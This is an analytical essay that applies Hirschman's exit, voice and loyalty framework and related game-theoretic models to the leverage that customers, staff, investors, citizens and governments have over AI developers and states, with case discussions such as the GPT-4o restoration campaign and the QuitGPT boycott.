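# Exit, voice and loyalty as checks on AI developers and states

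## Hirschman's argument and the groups that can use it on an AI holder

People who are badly served by an organization can leave it or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and scholars have since applied his ideas to shops, schools, trade unions, political parties and whole countries. Both responses are also open to people who object to the conduct of an AI holder, meaning a company or state that controls frontier AI systems, the most capable available. A customer can cancel a chatbot subscription. An engineer can resign from the developer that trains the chatbot, or stay and argue. Neither response is certain to change the holder's conduct. Hirschman explained how leaving and complaining can each fail, and how one can weaken the other.

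Hirschman began from the assumption that every organization sometimes slips. Managers grow careless, or a product gets worse while its price stays the same, for reasons that could be fixed. He wanted to know what makes managers fix them. Economists of his day mostly answered that competition does. Disappointed buyers go elsewhere, revenue falls, and managers either improve or lose the business. Political scientists studied votes and protests and paid little attention to people who leave. Hirschman thought both accounts were incomplete. His example among economists was Milton Friedman, who had argued for school vouchers because they would let parents express their views directly, by moving their children, instead of through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that somebody less well trained in economics might suppose that "the direct way of expressing views is to express them!"

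Exit means withdrawing from a relationship with an organization, as when a household drops its internet provider after a month of bad connections. The household doesn't have to explain its decision. That makes exit easy to use but hard to interpret, because the provider may never learn why it lost the customer.

Hirschman defines voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs. A tenant who asks the landlord to mend the boiler is using voice, and so is the tenants' association that takes the landlord to court. Voice takes more effort than exit and often requires people to act together, but it communicates their reasons.

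Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to speak up. A football supporter is loyal in this sense if she renews her season ticket after a terrible year and then spends the next one shouting at the directors. The word has since acquired a second meaning, which has caused much confusion.

### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman's idea came from his study of development projects in the 1960s, when he found Nigeria's state railway performing badly even on traffic that should have suited it. Groundnuts from the north had to travel about 800 miles to the ports of Lagos and Port Harcourt. A railway should have the advantage in carrying bulky cargo that far, but lorries were taking the business. On the usual reasoning, this competition should have pushed the railway's managers to do better, but it had not.

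Hirschman argued that the managers had little fear of losing revenue because they could count on the national treasury to cover the gap. They would have feared an angry public more. But the shippers with the most at stake, who would have made the most trouble for ministers, could send their freight by lorry instead. Competition therefore took away money the managers could do without, and it also removed the likeliest protesters. Hirschman thought those customers would have protested loudly if the railway had been the only way to the sea.

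The Nigerian railway is a single case, and this is only one reading of it. Nobody observed the railway without lorries competing with it, so the claim that captive customers would have forced a reform is a conjecture, though a plausible one. The explanation also requires managers who do not much mind losing customers but would mind a protest. The managers of an ordinary shop do mind losing customers. Whether those of an AI holder do depends on who funds it. A state that funds an AI system out of taxes is rather like the railway, and a developer that lives mainly on investors' capital might be too, at least while the capital lasts. A developer that needs its subscription income is more like the shop. A wave of cancellations is therefore evidence of pressure only if the people in charge mind losing those customers.

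### What easy exit does to voice

The railway example leads to the book's best-known claim, that easy exit weakens voice. Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, while switching to a decent alternative is a sure improvement, so the better the alternative, the fewer people complain. Hirschman added that voice is an art that people learn by practising and lose where leaving is always convenient.

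The people who leave first are often those who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman's illustration was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about teaching notice first, and they move their children to a private school if they can afford it. These parents were also the most able to tell the head teacher what had gone wrong. The school has little financial reason to win them back, since its budget does not come from fees. Hirschman suggested that a tight monopoly might be preferable in such cases, at least for the school.

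The most demanding people leave early only when something better is available, usually at a higher price. If the only alternatives are worse, they are the last to go, because they have the most to lose by moving. When an expensive private school declines, for example, its keenest parents tend to stay and push for improvements. The most demanding users of the best AI model on the market likewise have nothing better to move to, so Hirschman's reasoning suggests that they would stay and complain longer than most. Users of a second-rank model are like the state-school parents, because they have something better to move to.

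Managers of a comfortable, inefficient monopoly may even welcome a little exit, because a competitor that takes only the most troublesome customers rids them of their critics. An electricity company with frequent power cuts, for example, gets fewer complaints once the factories that complained most have bought their own generators. Hirschman saw the same thing in politics. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go abroad, and he wrote that the region's generous practice of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A run of resignations or cancellations is therefore ambiguous evidence, since it may be hurting an organization or making life easier for the people who run it.

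Exit can also fail without a monopoly. If several suppliers are equally bad, dissatisfied customers circulate among them, and each firm gains new customers about as fast as it loses old ones. No manager sees sales fall, and customers spend their energy looking for a better product that nobody sells. Hirschman called this "competition as collusive behaviour". Even where sales do fall, he thought that recovery depends on having both alert customers, whose departure warns the firm, and inert ones, whose continued custom keeps it in business while it improves, because a firm that loses everyone at once fails before it can improve.

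People who leave an organization can still be affected by it. Parents who choose a private school still live among people whom the state school educated. Hirschman made this point about public goods, which everyone in a community shares whether or not they pay, and about public evils, which are harms shared in the same way. Many of the harms people fear from frontier AI are public evils. Someone who cancels a subscription because a developer neglects safety remains as exposed to an accident as before.

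The argument so far favours voice over easy exit. But Hirschman also held that the possibility of exit, while making people less willing to use voice, makes the voice they do use more effective. Managers have more reason to listen to a customer who might leave than to one who cannot.

A small calculation, which is not Hirschman's, shows how the halves pull against each other. Suppose that a repair is worth 100 to a customer, that complaining costs her 10 in time and trouble, and that she can complain first and still leave if nothing happens. With no alternative at all, a complaint is worth making if she puts its chance of success above 10%. If a rival offers her 40 of the 100, the chance has to be above about 17%. If the rival offers 80, it has to be above 50%. In symbols, she speaks up when

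p × (V − e) > c

where p is the chance that the complaint works, V is the value of the repair, c is the cost of complaining, and e is the value of the alternative after switching costs, meaning whatever she loses in money, time, data or habit by moving. Better alternatives raise e, and this makes complaint less worthwhile. They may also raise p, because managers now have something to lose, and this makes it more worthwhile. Nothing in the formula settles which effect wins.

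Most disagreements over whether a group can discipline an AI holder are about which effect of being unable to leave is larger. People who cannot leave have a strong reason to organize, but the holder can more easily ignore their complaints. Someone who thinks the first effect is larger will not worry much if users, staff or governments depend on a few developers, while someone who thinks the second is larger will expect those groups to go unheard.

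Hirschman thought voice works best when people could leave but do not leave at the first disappointment. In his account, loyalty keeps alert members inside long enough to speak, while they can still threaten to leave. He thought people who cannot leave can also have power. Party activists with no other party to turn to have the strongest motive to make themselves heard, and he cited the Republican Party's nomination of Barry Goldwater in 1964 as a case where such activists got their way at the expense of voters in the centre.

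### When people speak up anyway

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay first published in 1974, four years after the book, Hirschman (1980) decided that he had been too timid in his case for voice. He revised two of his assumptions about cost and added a point about ignorance.

Hirschman had treated voice as a chore until the protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University in 1970 persuaded him that people sometimes want to take part for its own sake. Normally a collective action problem holds them back, because everyone in a group gains if the group acts, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. When people feel strongly about a public matter, however, taking part in the struggle can be the closest thing to winning it, and the effort becomes a benefit. Hirschman therefore predicted that customers would stop buying a food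 that started to taste worse or a car that was ugly, but would protest over health hazards and unsafe cars. Shareholders' behavior seemed to support this. They had long followed the Wall Street rule of selling when they disliked the management, but over pollution and racial discrimination some large institutions, especially universities, preferred to keep their shares and press for change.

On this account, people should be more likely to use voice when they object to an AI holder's safety record or military work than when they object to its prices. The prediction covers how many people speak, not whether anyone listens, and Hirschman described such bursts of participation as unstable.

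Hirschman's second revision concerned exit, which he had assumed was easy unless loyalty got in the way. A firm that buys a specialized component often spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and it would have to spend both again to teach another. Such a firm will complain before it leaves, even if it feels no loyalty. Similarly, a company that stays with its AI supplier may be content or loyal, or it may have built its software around one model and dread the work of moving.

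Hirschman argued that complaints are especially useful when people want a service before anyone knows how to provide it well, because the provider can learn a lot from detailed complaints and very little from customers who leave silently. His example was day care for small children, where neither parents nor providers could say exactly what good care was. Frontier AI seems to fit this description, since developers cannot fully predict how their own systems will behave. If so, a developer whose critics leave loses useful information as well as their business.

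### Barry's objections

The political philosopher Brian Barry made the most thorough early attack on Hirschman's book. In *Review Article* (1974), he criticized its internal logic, and two of his objections have lasted.

One objection was that loyalty is an "ad hoc equation-filler". Hirschman can say that people who stay and complain when they could leave are loyal, and that those who leave have run out of loyalty. Loyalty explains nothing unless someone measures it separately, before people choose. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies directly to claims about AI companies. If few employees resign from a developer, that doesn't prove they are devoted to its mission, because they may be waiting for their shares to vest.

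Barry also objected that Hirschman had merged two decisions, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or keep quiet. Together they give four combinations, but the contrast between exit and voice highlights only two, leaving silently and staying to speak. A researcher who resigns and publishes her reasons has used both exit and voice, while a colleague who disagrees just as strongly but keeps his job and says nothing has used neither. The views of silent stayers are the hardest to judge, because contentment, fear and hopelessness look the same from outside.

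Later writers largely accepted the second objection. Hirschman (2008) states in *Exit and voice*, a dictionary entry, that the two responses are not mutually exclusive. A game-theoretic model of the relation between citizens and governments included the option of staying silent and called it loyalty. This is the source of the second meaning, in which loyalty is staying and accepting the loss, with no attachment implied.

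Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, judged the empirical results to that date somewhat disappointing given how perceptive the original idea was. They attributed this to the scheme being less simple than it looks, and argued that researchers must separate different kinds of exit, voice and loyalty before they can test how these are related. Keith Dowding and Peter John did so in a 2012 book, which followed a panel of British citizens over five years. As Simmons describes it in *Book Review*, they divided private voice from collective voice and treated loyalty as a form of social investment. The division between kinds of voice is useful here because a customer who campaigns for safer models shares the gain with everybody, and so runs into the collective action problem, while one who disputes her own bill keeps whatever she wins.

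The evidence is mixed even for the claim that easy exit weakens voice. In a survey experiment on publicly funded doctors' services in the United Kingdom, the number of alternatives had no effect on voice, and the researchers found no sign that loyalty altered the relationship between the two. A response from the provider did raise satisfaction and make people less inclined to leave. A survey experiment differs from a real dispute with a doctor, and even more from one with an AI developer, so this result hardly refutes Hirschman. But it is a reason to check for the effect in each case instead of assuming it.

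### Five groups and an AI holder

Five groups have a relationship with an AI holder that they could end or try to change. The holder may be a company or a state, and what counts as leaving depends on which it is. Hirschman wrote about versions of several of these relationships. His 1970 book discusses officials who disagree with a policy but do not resign, and *Exit, Voice, and the State* applies his scheme to whole countries.

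Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice, because boycotters leave but say what would bring them back. An act can be treated as at least partly voice if the organization has heard a demand that it could meet. People can also belong to more than one group. An engineer at a frontier developer may own its shares, use its models and vote in the country that regulates it, and may have little power in one of these roles and much more in another.

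In the table, an open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so others can run it without the developer's continuing permission.

| Group | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cancelling a subscription or contract; moving work to a rival or to an open-weight model | Complaining; bargaining over terms; criticizing in public; suing |
| Investors | Selling shares; declining to put in more money | Voting shares; proposing resolutions; pressing directors in private |
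| Employees | Resigning from the company, or from the state body that runs the system | Objecting internally; signing open letters; refusing tasks; reporting misconduct to outsiders |
| Citizens | Emigrating from a state that holds or hosts frontier AI; moving savings or a business abroad | Voting; petitioning; protesting; suing the state or the company |
| Governments | Ending a contract; changing supplier; withdrawing from an arrangement with another state | Negotiating; setting conditions for purchases; regulating; suing; protesting through diplomats |

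## Testing whether an organization will give way

Whether a complaint is worth making depends partly on p, the chance that it works. Hirschman offered no way to calculate p. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) derives it from what each side stands to gain and lose, in a game where loyalty means staying and accepting the loss. The paper is about a citizen and a government, but the reasoning fits any organization and any member who might leave it, including a customer or an employee.

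In Hirschman's account, managers had slipped by accident and might be glad to hear about it. Clark and colleagues assume instead that the organization has deliberately taken something from the member, as when a company gives its subscribers less for the same price. The organization already knows what it did, so a complaint can only work as a warning of what the member will do next.

### The moves and the solution

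The organization has taken a benefit from a member, and its value is set to 1. She can leave, stay and say nothing, or speak, which lowers her payoff by c. If she speaks, the organization either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it ignores her, she again chooses whether to leave or stay. There are therefore five possible endings.

| Ending | Member gets | Organization gets |
|---|---|---|
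| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She speaks and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She speaks, is ignored and leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She speaks, is ignored and stays | −c | 1 + L |

E is the share of her loss that the member recovers by leaving, after switching costs. If E is 0.4, leaving recovers 40% of the loss, and if E is negative, leaving is worse than staying and accepting the loss. L is what keeping the member is worth to the organization.

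Game theorists solve a game like this from the end, since each choice depends on what the player expects to follow. A member who has spoken without success has already lost c, so she leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. Clark and colleagues call a member's exit threat credible when E is above 0.

The organization can work out before it replies whether the member would leave if ignored. If E is 0 or less, she would stay, so the organization ignores her however much it values her, because ignoring her yields 1 + L and giving way yields only L. If E is above 0, she would leave, so the organization has to choose between keeping the benefit, worth 1, and keeping the member, worth L. It gives way only if L is above 1, which is the condition for calling the organization dependent on her.

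The member can work all this out too before she opens her mouth. If the organization would ignore her, speaking wastes c, so she leaves or stays without a word. If it would give way, speaking brings her 1 − c and leaving brings her E, so she speaks as long as E is no more than 1 − c. Voice is both used and heeded only when

0 < E ≤ 1 − c and L > 1

Under these assumptions p is always either 1 or 0. Clark and colleagues concluded that Hirschman had the logic backwards when he wrote that people decide whether to leave based on what voice might achieve. In their game, voice achieves something only because the member might leave. They also found that, contrary to the common view, a good exit option doesn't bring influence by itself, because an organization that doesn't need the member will let her go.

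L is the developer's loss from a customer's exit relative to the disputed benefit, which is set to 1, so it changes with the demand. Suppose a corporate customer is worth $3 million in profit to an AI developer. In a dispute over a $1 million price rise, L is 3, and the developer gives way if the customer would otherwise leave. In a dispute over a practice that earns the developer $6 million, L is 0.5, and the developer does not give way to the same customer. A victory over prices is therefore weak evidence that customers could change a developer's safety practices or its military contracts.

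### Four cases

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration, as nobody has measured these payoffs for a real developer. Each row gives the member's payoff from each opening move, allowing for the organization's reply.

| Relation | L | E | c | Leave | Speak | Stay silent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber to an expensive plan | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Speaks, and the developer gives way |
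| One casual user | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | Leaves without a word |
| Firm with software built around one model | 3 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | Stays and accepts the loss |
| Engineer with an excellent job offer | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | Leaves, though speaking would have worked |

Something like the subscriber's case happened in October 2026. OpenAI had intended to reduce usage limits on its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan without lowering the price. After subscribers complained, it cancelled the cut on October 29, the day it was due to begin, and announced higher limits for several plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). An executive credited the subscribers' feedback. The episode fits a high L and a positive E, since these customers pay a lot and have other developers to choose from. But nobody outside OpenAI knows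 how many would have left, or how much the concession cost.

The casual user is in a weaker position because a developer can rarely change a policy for one person. Giving way to her means giving way to everyone, which costs far more than her subscription brings in, so her true L is probably well below 0.5. She may have no influence even if she can leave very easily. A low L is consistent with the claim that individual users have "trivially little leverage" over AI companies, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025).

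The firm in the third row is a valuable customer but gets nothing, because the developer can see that it would rather absorb a price rise than rebuild and retest its software to move. Doubling L to 6 would change nothing, but a tested second supplier that raised E from −0.5 to 0.1 would lead the firm to complain, and the complaint would succeed. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) includes the risk of relying on a single AI vendor among the questions raised by the share offering of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

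The engineer could have got what she wanted by asking, but she leaves because a rival's offer restores nine tenths of what she lost without an argument. Clark and colleagues explain in the same way why wealthy parents leave state schools. If objecting reduced the engineer's payoff by 0.05 instead of 0.2, she would stay and object.

### What behavior reveals about power

The casual user and the engineer both leave without complaining, but the organization would have ignored the user's complaint and given way to the engineer's. A run of quiet resignations from a developer therefore doesn't prove that objecting inside the company is useless. How managers react when someone gives notice is better evidence. If they offer to meet her objection, she could probably have bargained with them before she resigned.

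Silence is just as hard to interpret. In the game, a member who says nothing has no credible exit threat, and the organization would ignore her whether or not it needed her. Her silence therefore doesn't show that the organization could do without her, or that she is content. East Germans seemed loyal for decades, until an opening in the Hungarian border gave them a way out.

Clark and colleagues then added an earlier move, in which the organization decides whether to take the benefit at all. In this version, an organization that depends on members who could leave doesn't take the benefit, because it would have to give it back or lose them. The strongest members therefore never need to complain. For example, a developer might drop a change to its terms because it knows its largest customer would object, and outsiders would never hear of the change.

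Any record of public disputes is biased because it leaves out groups that were strong enough to prevent a dispute. An assessor who counts the protests against AI developers and works out how many succeeded will miss all of these groups. Students of international relations have a similar problem with deterrence, because crises occur only where deterrence has already failed. The assessor learns more by comparing how a developer treats groups that differ in their ability to leave, or how it treats one group before and after a new rival appears.

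People speak in vain only because they misjudge the organization; with full information, nobody would. Suppose a member puts the probability that the organization needs her at r. If she speaks and it doesn't need her, she can still leave. Speaking is then worthwhile when r × (1 − E) > c, which is the earlier rule for complaining with p replaced by r and the value of the repair set to 1. With E at 0.4 and c at 0.2, she speaks if r is above a third, and some members who speak will find that the organization doesn't need them.

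The organization can also misjudge, which helps members who have nowhere to go. Suppose it thinks a complaining member would leave with probability q. Giving way is worth L to the organization, while ignoring her is worth 1 + (1 − q) × L on average. It therefore gives way when q is above 1/L. If L is 3, it must believe that the chance of losing her is above one in three. If the concession is so small that L is 20, a chance of just over 5% is enough. A captive member can benefit from this doubt by complaining as if she might leave, as long as she doesn't reveal that she can't.

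The campaign to save GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, may be an example. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found attachment to the model in about 27% and reliance on it for work or other practical purposes in about 13%.

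If these users could not leave, the game with full information implies that OpenAI should have ignored them. But OpenAI could not easily tell who would stay, and at least one protester wrote about getting used to Gemini, Google's rival model. If restoring an old model cost much less than the subscriptions at risk were worth, even a modest chance of losing them would have justified restoring it. Bad publicity may also explain the reversal. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show how many customers OpenAI stood to lose.

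### When members can bargain

A complaint in this game is a demand that the organization can accept or reject. Gehlbach's earlier *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006) treated voice as more like forming a union. Members who bear a cost, w, to organize get a share in setting policy.

In his model the leaders of an organization choose a policy x between 0 and 1, which gives the members x and the leaders 1 − x. If the members leave, they get a and the leaders get b. These add up to less than 1, so both sides gain by avoiding a break. Leaders who face unorganized members offer just enough to keep them, which is a. If the members have organized, the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, and the members get (1 + a − b)/2. Organizing is therefore worth the trouble when

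w < (1 − a − b)/2

Suppose that b is 0.2 and w is 0.15. If a is 0.4, unorganized members get 0.4. By organizing they get 0.6, or 0.45 after the cost, so they organize. If a rises to 0.6, they get 0.6 without organizing and only 0.55 after the cost of organizing, so they don't organize. Better exit options have made them less vocal but better off. Both effects that Hirschman described are present, but at different stages. Easy exit discourages members from organizing, and it strengthens those who already have.

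Loyalty can have the reverse effect in the same example. If attachment makes leaving more painful, a might fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The members then organize and win the same 0.6 they used to get without organizing, but lose 0.15 to the effort. Gehlbach called this kind of loyalty an exit tax. Loyalty can also be a sense of duty that makes organizing less of a burden, which he called a voice subsidy. If a stays at 0.6 and w falls to 0.05, the members organize and end up with 0.65. To tell the two kinds apart, he suggested looking at how well leaders treat their loyal members. An AI developer that gives its most devoted staff the worst terms is probably benefiting from an exit tax.

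Members can also win less by organizing when their leaders would suffer less from a break. Gehlbach's example was Russia in the 1990s, where many workers quietly put up with months of unpaid wages. These debts were concentrated among employers that dominated the local labor market and had little to fear from workers leaving. The workers could expect little from bargaining, so few organized.

Gehlbach also found that leaders always gain by making it harder for members to organize, but can gain or lose by restricting exit. Members who cannot leave will accept less, but they also have more reason to organize. An assessor should therefore expect organizations to obstruct voice more consistently than exit, and treat a generous severance package combined with a strict confidentiality clause as a warning sign.

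The two models differ most over people who cannot leave. In Clark and colleagues' game, they get nothing if the organization knows they cannot leave. In Gehlbach's model, members for whom a is 0 can still organize and win 0.4 with the numbers above, because he assumes that organized members always get half of the gain from avoiding a break. That assumption suits a workforce with a recognized union or a customer whose contract requires renegotiation. It suits a crowd of angry users much less well, since nothing obliges a developer to negotiate with them. For most groups that deal with AI holders, Clark and colleagues' game seems the safer starting point, although its critics reply that being trapped is a powerful reason to organize.

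### What the models leave out

Both models make the strong assumption that members can act together whenever it pays them to. Clark and colleagues wrote that solving the collective action problem may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient. A million subscribers may together be worth far more to a developer than what it took from them, which puts L well above 1 for the group, but each subscriber may still leave the protesting to others. *Silicon Sovereigns* suggests, by comparison with organized labor, that organized users might have more say. Until such an organization exists, it is safer to use the L of the people who would actually leave.

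The models also assume that the dispute is over a fixed amount, so the organization loses whatever the member recovers. When the parties produce something jointly, a moderately good exit option can hurt everyone. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, studied federations whose member governments benefit from a common market but are each tempted to cheat. The others deter cheating by threatening to cheat in return, which hurts them all. A government that could do tolerably well outside the union would leave rather than accept a harsh punishment, so only mild punishments are possible. Cheating then increases and the union becomes less productive. Bednar found that exit options help members only when they are better than belonging to a thriving union, and advised members with worse options to make leaving as unattractive for themselves as they can.

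An agreement between AI developers to limit dangerous research would have much the same structure. If each developer could leave without losing much, the others would find it hard to punish violations, and all of them might be less safe than if leaving were harder.

The payoffs don't include people outside the relationship. A developer and its customer may settle a dispute in a way that satisfies them both but exposes everyone else to more risk. Clark and colleagues warned that an organization giving way is not inherently good, since the benefit in dispute may be an unfair advantage over others. For example, customers who force a developer to weaken its safeguards against misuse have exercised voice successfully but left the public worse off.

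Two further assumptions make voice look weaker than it sometimes is. The first is that the organization knew what it was doing. If nobody at the company had noticed a fault, a complaint from a captive customer may be enough, because fixing the fault costs the company little and may save it money. The second is that a protest does the same damage whether or not the organization gives way, so the damage doesn't affect its decision in the game. But some lawsuits and strikes continue until the organization concedes. If the remaining damage would be worth more than 1, the organization does better to concede, even to people who can't leave.

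### Questions to ask of every group

An assessor needs to know whether the group would do better by leaving than by staying on the worse terms, and the existence of rivals doesn't settle that. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or terminate their contracts with little or no notice. Those customers have a legal right to leave, but a customer's E also depends on the cost of rebuilding its systems around another model. Anthropic has also been offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel, and a customer who accepts has a much lower E until the contract ends. Public threats to leave are poor evidence, because members who can't leave also have good reason to make them. A successful trial of another supplier, or the experience of similar customers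 who have moved, is much better evidence.

Revenue is the obvious place to check whether an organization needs the group. Anthropic's two largest customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, as McEachran reported, while in the first nine months of 2026 the top five together made up about 25% and none exceeded 10%, so losing any one of them had become easier to bear. But Anthropic had also committed to buying at least $475 billion of computing power, much of it payable however little its customers use, so it badly needs its customers as a whole. Revenue can also exaggerate dependence, because a developer with more demand than computing power can sell a lost customer's share to someone else. The answer also depends on what the group demands, since an organization may be willing to give up a price rise to keep the group, but not a whole line of business.

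A customer who speaks up may lose an hour on the phone, while an employee may lose her career. Clark and colleagues count reprisals such as dismissal or imprisonment as part of c, what a person loses by speaking, so an organization can silence people by punishing a few of them. The people who have spoken out are a misleading sample, because they probably had less to lose than those who kept quiet. It is better to ask what happened to them afterwards, and what agreements the others have signed.

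The game treats the organization as a single player, but the person who can grant a demand may not be the one who suffers when the group leaves, as on the Nigerian railway. In a company, who must respond to a demand depends on who appoints and can remove the people in charge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. On most other matters put to stockholders, an entity belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the votes. Shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry almost no voting rights. A sales manager can settle a complaint about usage limits and will mind losing the account. But someone who wants Anthropic to stop training a model has to persuade directors whose seats mostly don't depend on customers or ordinary shareholders, so L is the loss those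 directors would see in the group's departure.

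## Customers: cancelling, switching and complaining

An individual can cancel a chatbot subscription in a couple of minutes, while a company may need months to move its software to another developer's model. The developer may hardly notice losing the individual but try hard to keep the company. For each kind of customer, an assessor should therefore ask whether they would be better off leaving and whether the developer needs them.

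### What an individual loses by moving

Keen users of AI often already use a second supplier. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which products they used, 82% had used at least two in the previous six months and 53% at least three. Respondents were almost equally satisfied with Claude, ChatGPT and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. Awan and colleagues concluded that switching costs are negligible, since a user only has to open another browser tab.

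The 82% figure is probably too high for the general public. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and about four fifths of their respondents used AI daily. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) reported that one in five chatbot users had more than one such app installed, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023. That may understate how many people use more than one assistant, since they can use one without installing its app.

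Awan and colleagues also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor, and the rest would give up AI tools. Actual switching is better evidence than stated intentions. The sample of Claude users was small, but 14 of the 45 had switched from another main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT.

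Habit may keep others from switching. Respondents who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another product rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues took this as a sign that people favor the first product they try. But some people who started with ChatGPT may have disliked it and stopped using it, and the survey didn't ask former users to rate it. If habit explains the gap, it could be mistaken for loyalty in Hirschman's sense, although it gives customers no reason to speak up.

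An assistant with months of stored conversations can also tailor its answers to the user. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists this history among the things that are hard to move between suppliers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of tasks tried is weak evidence of growing attachment because it is a running total and can't fall. Rivals can also make switching easier. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) noted that Anthropic had recently given Claude a feature for importing memories when the boycott of ChatGPT took off. An assessor could ask people who have switched how long the new assistant took to become as useful as the old one.

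### What a business loses by moving

Some switching costs are large, but customers seldom pay them. A model has to process a project's whole history for each new request about it. Suppliers keep the processed history in a temporary store called a cache and charge much less for reusing it. A new supplier has nothing in its cache, so it charges the full rate for the customer's first request. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) reports a test that sent the same text to a DeepSeek model that had already cached it and to a Qwen model that had not. Qwen's charge was 1,225% higher for a text of 10,000 tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word, and 2,529% higher for 200,000 tokens.

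Yet Qwen charged 44% to 47% less than DeepSeek for text that neither had cached. The large premium is the caching discount that the customer loses by leaving, and it applies mainly to the first request, because after that the new supplier has its own cache. Suppose a repeat request costs $1 with either supplier and the first request to the new one costs $26. The extra $25, spread over the next 100 requests, adds 25 cents to each. That would discourage a firm from switching back and forth, but would do little to discourage it from leaving for good.

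Other obstacles to switching last longer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points to the different formats that suppliers' models use to call other software, and to the memories and databases that the supplier hosts. A shared protocol solves only part of the problem, so moving can become harder even while the price of text falls. A rival supplier may also be short of computing power. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that serving an additional client may then cost so much that the client is stuck with its first supplier. A firm that claims it could leave should be able to name a rival that has tested the firm's workload and has the capacity to run it.

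OpenRouter is a marketplace through which customers can send requests to many developers' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, handled about 80% of its traffic, even though they cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that performed about 90% as well. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, attributes this to the value of a better model, which can save an hour of a programmer's time for a few dollars. That explanation is more convincing than the one in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, which treats the pattern as a sign of switching costs, because OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than almost anyone. Even so, their threat to leave is weak as long as every alternative is worse.

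Customers go elsewhere when a product disappoints them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026, and early testers criticized it harshly. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Huxiu also reported that OpenAI had reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool. The reversal fits the view that a developer needs its business customers more when its sales have stalled.

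Market shares are less informative about how many customers leave. Alberto reported that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27% by early 2026, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. If total spending grew fivefold in that time, OpenAI's business sales would still have risen by 170%. New customers may have chosen Anthropic without many old ones leaving OpenAI, so an assessor needs to know how many existing customers ended or reduced their contracts.

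Customers can also have power over suppliers without switching. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese suppliers since early 2025, even for customers who never used it. The exit, voice and loyalty game predicts this effect when a threat to leave is credible, but a count of departures would not include it.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

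QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, started in January 2026. Its organizers said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, that it was prompted by a donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* put Brockman's donation at $25 million. Some supporters also objected that US immigration authorities were screening résumés with a system built on an OpenAI model. The campaign had just over 17,000 signed pledges in its early weeks, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

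The campaign grew suddenly at the end of February, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced that it would supply the Pentagon's classified network instead. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dated the announcement to Friday, February 27, and Lee to Saturday. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, valued the contract at up to $200 million and described users posting guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude. By Saturday Claude was the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that analysts advised users to export old conversations before leaving.

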